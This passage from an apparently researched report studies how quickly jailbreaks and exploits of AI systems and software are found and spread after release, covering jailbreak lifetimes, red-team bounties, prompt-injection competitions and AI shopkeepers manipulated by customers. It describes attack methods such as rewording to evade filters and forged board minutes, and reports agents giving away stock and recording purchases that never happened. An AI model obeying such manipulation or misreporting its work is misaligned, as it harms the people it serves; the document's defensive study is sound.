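| Large families, average jailbreak | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Large families, best jailbreak | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Smaller families, average jailbreak | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Smaller families, best jailbreak | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

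Jailbreaks of the kinds that appeared in early 2023 mostly still worked on the June version of OpenAI's model and mostly failed on the November one. For the family that appeared on 8 January, this gives a working life of between five and ten months. The range can't be narrowed much, because Shen and colleagues tested frozen versions of the model, and OpenAI may have changed the public chatbot between those dates. One of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days, but it may have stopped working well before the end of that period.

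In the November figures, the average jailbreak made the model less likely to answer than no jailbreak at all. Shen and colleagues found that the model refused even "what is the result of 1 + 1" when one of the old jailbreaks came with it. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Such a safeguard can quickly stop a text that thousands of people are copying, but rewording the text can evade it, as with a spam filter that looks for particular words. Automatic rewording raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Beating the original rate took fewer than four rewordings on average.

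Popular jailbreaks seem to have stopped working sooner. Large and small families of jailbreaks worked about equally well until June, but in November the only three jailbreaks that still got answers to more than 80% of the questions came from small families. OpenAI was presumably more likely to see and block the popular ones. Someone who wanted an exploit to last had a good reason to keep it within a small group, so the jailbreaks researchers can collect are probably not the most durable.

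### Jailbroken on the first day

Several people have announced jailbreaks of major new models within hours or days of their release. On 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that appeared to show the models giving instructions for making illegal drugs and weapons. Three days later NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, said it had needed less than 24 hours to get OpenAI's GPT-5 to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail. It had made a similar announcement about xAI's Grok 4 in July, two days after that model came out.

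The Grok 4 claim is the most useful of the three because it included success rates. NeuralTrust reported that its method worked 67% of the time for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for a drug recipe and 30% for a toxin. This is good evidence that somebody could get some forbidden answers within two days, though the method often failed. The GPT-5 announcement was based on one kind of answer. Pliny's screenshots covered more subjects, which makes a general bypass more plausible, but they leave out failed attempts. Neither Pliny nor NeuralTrust published a test on hundreds of questions like the one in Shen and colleagues' study.

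A single forbidden answer is weak evidence that a jailbreak works, because models sometimes give such answers without one. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with no jailbreak, answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying and 9% of those about malware, although OpenAI's rules forbade both. A claim to have jailbroken a model should therefore include the model's answers to the same questions asked plainly. Each question should also be asked several times, since a model may refuse four times and answer on the fifth.

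The time to a first jailbreak is also easy to misread. Jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June 2023 version as on the March one, so a person with saved jailbreak texts could have jailbroken the June version within minutes of its release. That discovery time would reflect how much the new model had in common with the old one, and would show very little about how quickly people find new weaknesses. Pliny had years of practice on other models, and NeuralTrust combined methods that researchers had published earlier. The total time a person had spent on related models before the first success would be more informative, but nobody reports it.

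Still, skilled people can quite plausibly get at least one forbidden answer from a new model on its first day. In November 2023, some old jailbreaks worked again after a few rewordings, which take minutes to type. That doesn't show how soon somebody will find a text that works on nearly every question for anyone who pastes it in. Developers try to measure this before release by paying outsiders to attack their models.

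### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

People have a plainer reason to look for tricks when a language model handles money, and the results show up in the accounts. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) calls the experiment close to a success but also lists many strange failures.

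Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. According to Anthropic, it refused to supply sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much easier to talk into a bad deal. Customers persuaded it to hand out numerous discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, a metal that had become popular in the office. Its steepest loss came from selling other metal cubes for less than they had cost.

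One employee pointed out to Claudius that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but started offering them again within days. Staff could therefore keep using the same trick, and they hardly needed to teach it to each other because it consisted of asking politely and persistently.

For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added another AI agent as its chief executive. They did not add special defences against manipulation. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) says that discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half after the chief executive was added. Loss-making weeks became rare.

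The new boss accounts for only part of the improvement. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers were still receiving some of the same generosity in other forms. Anthropic thought that making Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price had helped more. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have reduced the number of discounts even if Claudius had become no harder to persuade.

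Customers then moved on to other tricks. One tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another convinced Claudius that the staff had elected a colleague to the job, and the people running the experiment had to take the business back. These weaknesses differed from the one behind the discounts, but they all probably arose because training the models to be helpful had made them too willing to believe and oblige customers.

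### Three weeks in a newsroom

By autumn 2025, Anthropic's staff were attacking Claudius less often, so the company brought in people who were new to it. In mid-November, Anthropic lent Claudius to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase without approval.

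Claudius, the shopkeeper, kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it, according to Joanna Stern's account of the trial for the Journal, reprinted by To Vima. Then the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to make everything free for a day. Soon afterwards a colleague told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging. Claudius set all its prices to zero. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a live fish and a PlayStation 5, and was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline has a smaller loss.

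After a week, Anthropic installed the newer version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was supervised by a second agent, the chief executive. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that never happened, which said the board had suspended the chief executive's powers. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

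The first version collapsed in days and the second in at most two weeks, a modest improvement at best. By then the reporter had learned a good deal about what Claudius would accept, so the second version faced a more experienced attacker. The journalists shared a Slack channel and worked in small groups to trick the machine, but it is hard to say how the tricks spread, because once one person had brought the prices down to zero, the others could take items for free without learning how it was done.

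Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the accumulated messages may have made Claudius lose track of its goals. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic offers to the public. A shop that started each conversation afresh might have taken longer to exploit. But the journalists got their free snacks without any technical knowledge, using skills from their work.

Later tests of Andon Labs' agents went better. Its founders, Petersson and Backlund, said on the Latent Space podcast (*Reality*) that newer models were less likely to quote prices that were too low. In 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. That is no great advance, because Claudius had turned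 down dangerous requests from the start. Vendo's rejection of a forged letter claiming official approval is more telling, because forged papers had worked in the Journal's newsroom about half a year earlier.

Vendo still had trouble handling the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time. Nobody gained from these mistakes, so this was a reliability failure, not an exploit.

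## What makes an exploit quick or slow to find?

A newsroom took days to persuade an AI shopkeeper to give away its stock, while KataGo's users apparently missed the ring trap for three years. Luck and the number of people trying could account for some of that difference. A simple formula shows how much those two factors can explain, and the cases it gets wrong help identify other factors. The best data for testing the formula come from ordinary software, because public databases have recorded flaws and their dates since 1999.

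### Chance and the number of attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of finding an exploit, whatever happened in earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one find is therefore

P(at least one find) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one find |
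| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 18% |
| 7,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

Twenty testers who make 100 attempts each will probably miss an exploit that a million users, making one attempt each, are almost certain to find. Under the formula, the number of attempts needed also depends heavily on luck. Among systems with this same *p*, one in twenty would be exploited within about 500 attempts, and another one in twenty would last 30,000. A program that lasts ten times as long as another therefore isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

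*N* is hard to estimate in advance. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the chance that an attack succeeds. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

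The formula leaves out learning, which raises *p* as people get to know a system. It also leaves out targeted search, such as a spammer starting with words common in legitimate mail instead of trying words at random.

People also find exploits faster when they share their failed attempts. Suppose there are 10,000 possible tricks and only one works. People who pool their failures never repeat one, so they are certain to find the trick within 10,000 attempts. People who choose at random and tell nobody have a 63% chance of finding it in the same number of attempts. Sharing makes little difference over the first 2,000 attempts (20% against 18%), because there are still few failures to avoid repeating.

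Skill also varies between people. An average success rate of 1 in 10,000 attempts could come from a population in which one person in a hundred has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and everyone else has none. If 2,000 of these people make one attempt each, the chance that someone finds the exploit is still 18%. If 20 people make 100 attempts each, the chance drops to 12%, because the group may well include nobody with the skill.

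The formula gives the chance of finding any exploit at all, but a particular one can stay hidden for much longer. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has roughly an even chance of going 12 years without being rediscovered. The estimate dates from 2017 and may no longer hold. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, perhaps because people who search with similar AI tools tend to look in the same places.

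### The honeymoon after release

If *p* and the rate of attempts stayed constant, people would take about as long to find a second flaw as the first. The first would take longer in about half of cases, or slightly fewer if each repair left fewer flaws to find.

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including the main operating systems and web browsers. They counted the days from each release to the first publicly disclosed flaw with a demonstrated exploit, and from that flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 62% of the releases. Its median was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. They call this early period of safety the honeymoon.

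The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The median ratios for open-source software (1.23) and closed-source software (1.48) are both below the overall figure, which is hard to explain when those two groups make up 97% of the releases. The share of releases with a honeymoon also varied by year, from 49% to 71%.

Clark and colleagues think that attackers' familiarity with the software affects how quickly they find the first flaw more than the software's quality does. The first flaws were not necessarily easy to spot, since 77% of them also affected older versions, where people had overlooked them. Honeymoons were relatively shorter when the first flaw was in old code that attackers had already had time to study. Some new versions also shipped with a flaw that was already public, much as old jailbreaks often work on a new language model. Counting those releases cuts the median wait to 83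 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so by that ratio there is no honeymoon.

Clark and colleagues suggest three ways finding one flaw could speed up finding a second. The second flaw may resemble the first, the finder's tools may be reusable, or the news may attract other attackers. Their data can't separate these effects from an increase in attempts. Windows XP had 28 known flaws in its first year and 119 in a later year, about six years after it went on sale. Clark and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of growing familiarity, but by then far more people were probably looking for flaws.

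The number of users mattered less in one case from cryptography. Clark, Blaze and Smith describe the history of Needham–Schroeder, a published method for two computers to agree on a secret key, in *Blood in the Water*. The method went a long time with few known attacks. In 1994 Paul Syverson described the general forms that attacks on it would take. An attack of that kind appeared in 1995, followed by four more in 1996 and another four in 1997. The method has only a few steps and anyone could read them, so researchers probably hadn't known what to look for before Syverson's work, although the first success may also have drawn more of them to the problem.

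### Which factors have causal evidence?

Seven factors plausibly affect how long people take to find an exploit or pass it on. The table gives an example of each and the best evidence that the factor itself makes a difference.

| Factor | Example | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tries | Freysa gave up its prize fund on the 482nd message | Experiments with attacking programs |
| Cost of failure | Testing an idea on OpenAI Five took five players and a long game | Comparison of cases |
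| Clear feedback | A spammer with an account behind the filter can see which messages arrive | Experiments with attacking programs |
| Fixed policy | A frozen KataGo kept falling for the same trap | Experiments, but only on known exploits |
| Reward | Timber Hill's program paid two traders about 5,500 kroner each time | Comparison of cases |
| Ease of copying | Tensor Trust players could paste in an attack that had just robbed them | Matched comparisons within one game |
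| Help from search programs | A program found the ring trap that KataGo's users had missed | A natural experiment among software firms |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of feedback. OpenAI's attacking model and Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters both did better when they could use replies. Both were automated, though, and a person might not be able to make much use of 3,000 replies.

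Experiments on spam filters and KataGo show that changing a system can stop a known exploit, but not that the change delays the next one.

The evidence on ease of testing and reward is weaker because the cases differ in several ways at once. For example, OpenAI's two Dota 2 bots differed in feedback and training as well as in how easy they were to test, so nobody can tell how much ease of testing mattered. The duopoly experiment is evidence that pay affects how people play, but not that it affects how soon they find an exploit.

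Anthropic's Project Glasswing came close to a real-world experiment on how much search programs help. Announced in April 2026, it gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these organisations with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's rules already excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the firms without it.

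Independent researchers did not get the model either, and many of them moved to other firms' software. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. This suggests the model was finding flaws that people would otherwise have found more slowly.

Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk also counts the flaws firms disclosed, which may differ from the number they found. But disclosures stayed near their 2025 average until early 2026 and then rose sharply as the firms began using the model, so the increase is hard to explain without the model.

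The study's results on attackers are less clear. At the firms with access, the share of flaws that attackers were already using when the firm disclosed them fell by 60% to 70%, depending on the comparison group, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. If disclosures double while the number exploited stays the same, the share halves, so much of the drop may come from extra flaws that no attacker would have used soon.

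### Who adjusts faster

Strategic classification is a theory of how people respond to a rule used to judge them. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then change his data at a cost. Contestant scores 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

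For example, a school might notice that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If it uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

Suppose a school place is worth $200 to a family, books cost $2 each, and the school wants children from homes that started with at least 150 books. If it requires 150, every family with 51 or more will get in, because even 99 extra books cost only $198. The school can correct for this by requiring 249. A family with 150 books would then spend $198 to qualify, but a family with 149 would have to spend $200, which is all the place is worth to them. The school now admits the right children, but some of their parents have to buy up to 99 useless books.

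Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Their method instead anticipates the changes people will make to game the rule. On data about review spam from a Brazilian social network, it outperformed a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming.

People often don't know the rule or respond to it perfectly, though the theory assumes they do. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found in user studies that people misjudge how much weight a rule gives each feature, so they put too much effort into some and too little into others. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) reports that, on data from experiments on hiring and medical treatment, a model with realistic human biases predicted people's changes more accurately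 than the perfectly rational one.

Hardt and colleagues also assume that Jury moves first and Contestant reacts. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on who adjusts faster, with the slower side leading. If the owner rarely changes the system, people can adapt to it as it stands, so the owner has to choose a rule with their reaction in mind. The roles reverse if the owner updates much more often than people adapt, and people then have to choose their behaviour with the owner's reaction in mind.

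Their running example is a spammer who changes his message once a week. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose he sends a million messages a week at a steady rate and can choose between two texts. The clever text gets 10% of messages past the current filter, but only 0.1% once the filter has retrained on it. The plain text gets 2% through at first and 1% after retraining.

| Text | Delivered in a week if the filter stays the same | Delivered in a week if the filter retrains after two hours |
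| --- | --- | --- |
| Clever | 100,000 | About 2,200 |
| Plain | 20,000 | About 10,100 |

A spammer facing a filter that never changes does best by studying its current weaknesses and sending clever text that exploits them. If the filter retrains quickly, he does better with plain text, which will still work after the filter has reacted. Fast retraining cuts his best result by about 90%.

The mathematical result requires one side to adapt much faster than the other, and it assumes that people learn steadily from their results. Under these conditions, Zrnic and colleagues prove that, for a common kind of classifier, both sides do better when the people being judged lead. An owner can therefore benefit from being faster than the users without making them worse off.

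A system that updates quickly can still be exploited. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on. This was possible because the algorithm reacted quickly. It is another case of strategic teaching, like holding production at 54 units in the duopoly, and frequent updates alone won't prevent it.

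### Has the time from disclosure to attack collapsed?

Software records also show how long attackers take to use a flaw after someone discloses it. This interval measures how fast exploits spread more than how fast people discover flaws, because everyone knows where to look after disclosure. If search programs make exploits easier to build, the interval should be getting shorter.

Several reports, including Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), say that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploit has collapsed. The website Zero Day Clock reports the steepest drop, from a median of 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to 68 days for 2021, about five for 2023 and zero for 2025. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses the site's data to argue that European product-safety rules are already out of date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes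 and quantifies the effects of AI on software*, the site predicts that the figure will drop to an hour in 2027 and eventually to a minute.

Other measurements show little change in recent years. The security company VulnCheck tracks the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the flaw's public record appeared. That share was 23.6% in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026), then 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record. In each year from 2022 to 2026, between 24% and 30% of these flaws were listed by the day of the record, with no trend, and the median delay from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days.

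Those medians understate how long attacks generally take, because they leave out everything slower than 90 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days among flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came after disclosure. But the 90-day limit makes the comparison between years much fairer, because each year's flaws have the same amount of time to be attacked.

Without such a limit, exploitation will look faster in recent years even if nothing has changed. Suppose attackers eventually use 100 of the flaws disclosed each year: 40 on the day of disclosure, 20 after 100 days and 40 after 1,000 days. For a year long past, all 100 are on record, the median time to exploitation is 100 days, and 40% were in use on the first day. For flaws disclosed six months ago, only the first 60 are on record, so the median is zero and 67% were in use on the first day. The Tom's Hardware article reports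 that none of this year's exploited flaws had lasted more than six weeks before being exploited, but the year's being unfinished would help to produce that pattern.

StackHawk (2026), a security company, acknowledges this bias but argues that it can only pull an average toward zero. That is wrong if some attacks come before disclosure. In the same example, suppose the 40 early attacks began 30 days before disclosure and the next 20 came 10 days after it. The average is 390 days over all 100 flaws but about −17 days over the 60 on record so far.

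The older figures have the opposite problem. CISA's list opened in November 2021, so a flaw from 2018 could only join it years later. To compensate, Zero Day Clock takes some earlier dates from a different source, which makes the years harder to compare. Mayoral-Vilches found a similar fall in a European database, but 1,628 of the 1,632 exploited flaws in it were also on CISA's list, so the finding provides little independent confirmation.

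Jericho (2026), who works on a competing database, points out in *Zero Day Clock* that the site also treats the date of a flaw's official record as the date of its disclosure. If attackers start using a flaw two weeks after its disclosure, and the official record appears two weeks after that, the site counts the attack as coming before disclosure. It lists 320 flaws attacked before disclosure for 2024, while Jericho's database has 89.

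Some of the fall in the time attackers take to exploit a flaw is probably real. Lbath and colleagues report that the average time from a patch to the first attack observed by Mandiant, a security company, fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average. Most of that drop came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, and Mayoral-Vilches says the same of the Zero Day Clock figures. The flat series from CISA and VulnCheck start too late to rule out a fall before 2022, but they are good evidence against a dramatic one since then.

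However, VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's public record to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This may partly reflect growth in the number of new flaws, since the number of records published rose by 45% from one half-year to the next. When more of the known flaws are new, the ones attackers use tend to be newer too, even if attackers work no faster. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of their record being published, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

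Building an exploit has become faster in demonstrations. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) reported that more than 70% of the exploits in one collection took a month or less to develop. The AI model Mythos Preview can write exploits for web browsers within hours of receiving a patch. Yet public exploit code took a median of 5 days to appear in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Attackers may not be using such models widely yet, or they may be using them in ways the catalogues miss.

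## What should red teams assume about attackers after release?

A red team that attacks a system before release makes only a small share of the attempts the system will eventually face. The owner has to judge from that sample how long the system will last in public. Owners usually assume that the testers resemble later attackers, that the testers have had enough time, that later attacks will look like the ones already tried, and that a system nobody broke is safe. Several large trials of language models since 2025 provide evidence on all four assumptions.

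### An invited test and a public challenge

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and stop the conversation when they detect forbidden content. To test them, Anthropic asked people to look for a universal jailbreak, in this case a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

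Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's 2025 web post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 of them took part over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give.

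Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version between 3 and 10 February 2025. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four winners $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

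The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so the public's success doesn't show that the testers missed something. The prototype the testers attacked refused so many harmless questions that it was impractical to use, which probably made it harder to break. Anthropic announced the main cash prizes for the public on the third day, and the first complete success came only about three days later. An automatic grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions.

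The invited test also exposed a software error outside the classifiers, which a red team that tested only them would have missed. The error let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

### A few people find the best attacks

Two competitions on AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases, had more participants. In the first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 invented workplaces. The second, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026), was about prompt injections planted in emails, files and web pages. An attack usually counted as successful only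 if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

| Trial | People | Effort | Result | Prize money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's invited test | 183 | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 offered |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Four people passed every level | $55,000 |
| First agent competition, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 successes | $171,800 |
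| Second agent competition, three weeks | 464 | 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successes | $40,000 |

Sponsors of the agent competitions paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack. Attackers succeeded at least some of the time against every model in both competitions. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Skill was very unevenly distributed. Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical successful attacks and found one group of 63 that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One person submitted all 63, and each of the next three groups also came from one person. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have concluded that no such general attacks existed.

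A red team needs people as skilled as the best few who will attack after release, and with as many different backgrounds, even if they don't resemble the average member of the public. The journalists who emptied Anthropic's vending machine used persuasion and forged board minutes, which a team of security engineers might not have tried.

Testers can also have an easier time than real attackers. Participants in the second competition could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone who plants text on a web page usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

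### How many hours are enough?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's protections against biological misuse, because they only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Breaking the protections of a model released six months later took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

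The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary widely by subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most of their effort into the subjects that worry them most, so a red team can infer little about other subjects from the hours it spent on one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties for four successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

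| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Answer checked together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time.

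The tester who found the one vulnerability in the newest version took 30 hours, but testers spent 1,736 hours on that version in total. An owner who budgets for 30 hours of testing is assuming that they will hire the one person who succeeds.

More hours from the same kind of tester may not be enough either. Bounty hunters made 569,000 queries to the third version without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

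Public use can quickly exceed any of these totals. Suppose a chatbot has two million users a day and one in a thousand spends half an hour trying to jailbreak it. That comes to 1,000 hours a day, so the public would pass the 1,736 hours of testing on the second day.

### Old attacks are a weak test

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods they adapted to each one, to see how far tests on fixed collections of old attacks can be trusted. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

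One defence, a model trained on examples of prompt injections, failed against 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Another repeated the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that task. It failed against about 1% of the fixed attacks and more than 95% of the adapted ones. The best of the four detection programs tested still let through 71% of the adapted attacks.

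Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the fixed attacks never worked, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The human figure combines the best efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. But an owner still has to worry about the best efforts of a crowd, because many members of the public can attack a system after release.

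Keeping the defence secret helped a little. One defence relied on a hidden test, and the search beat it 76% of the time without information about the test and 95% of the time with that information.

Old attacks are still worth running, because a system that fails against them is clearly not ready. Zou and colleagues took 4,700 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

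Training a defence against an attacker that keeps changing works better than training it on a fixed set of attacks. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a program that screens requests to a chatbot this way, and it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 36.0% to 4.6%. An existing program trained on a fixed collection cut it to 8.9%. But a defence that lets through 4.6% of jailbreaks is still unlikely to stop someone who can try a hundred times.

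### Why automated attackers succeed early

Automated attackers cost much less than people, so owners may want to use them to decide when to stop testing. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), one model attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five other models judged the answer harmful.

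| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to persuade, so a red team's results for one version may not apply to the next. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

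In the last kind of attack, just over half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). These shares are approximate because the totals differ from the study's counts of confirmed jailbreaks, 393 and 685. Franco concludes that extra steps have diminishing returns.

That conclusion may be right for this program, but there are good reasons not to extend it to people. The search stopped after three steps, so it could not have found anything that takes a person 30 hours. Easy requests also drop out early, so successes can fall at each step even if the attacker gets no worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests have a 60% chance of working at each step and the other 900 have a 1% chance. The attacker will succeed on about 69 requests at the first step, 33 at the second and 18 at the third.

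People also learn from one request to the next. In the second agent competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of tailing off. Some of those successes reused earlier tricks, so new tricks may have been getting rarer. In Anthropic's public challenge, the complete successes all came at the end. Complete success was harder to achieve than a single harmful answer, but it matters most if the owner is worried about somebody getting help with a weapon.

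### Estimating what the testers missed

A red team that keeps good records can estimate how much it has missed. The method, known as Good–Turing estimation, comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing. Biologists can use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen, and Marcel Böhme has applied it to software testing. If *n* is the number of attempts and *f*₁ is the number of successful attack types that appeared exactly once, then

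chance that the next attempt shows a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

Suppose a red team makes 5,000 attempts and finds 12 types of attack that worked exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new type of attack is 12 / 5,000, or 0.24%. To see why, imagine shuffling the attempts and setting the last one aside. It succeeds with a type that didn't work in the other 4,999 only if that type worked exactly once in all 5,000, which is true of 12 attempts.

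The 0.24% risk of a new type applies to every attempt, so the discovery formula gives an even chance of seeing one within about 290 more attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000. The 0.24% estimate is rough, because a count of 12 is compatible with a true figure from about 0.12% to 0.42%.

If all 5,000 of a red team's attempts fail, the estimated success rate is zero, but a true rate of 0.06% would produce the same result one time in twenty. At that rate, the public would have an even chance of at least one success within about 1,200 attempts.

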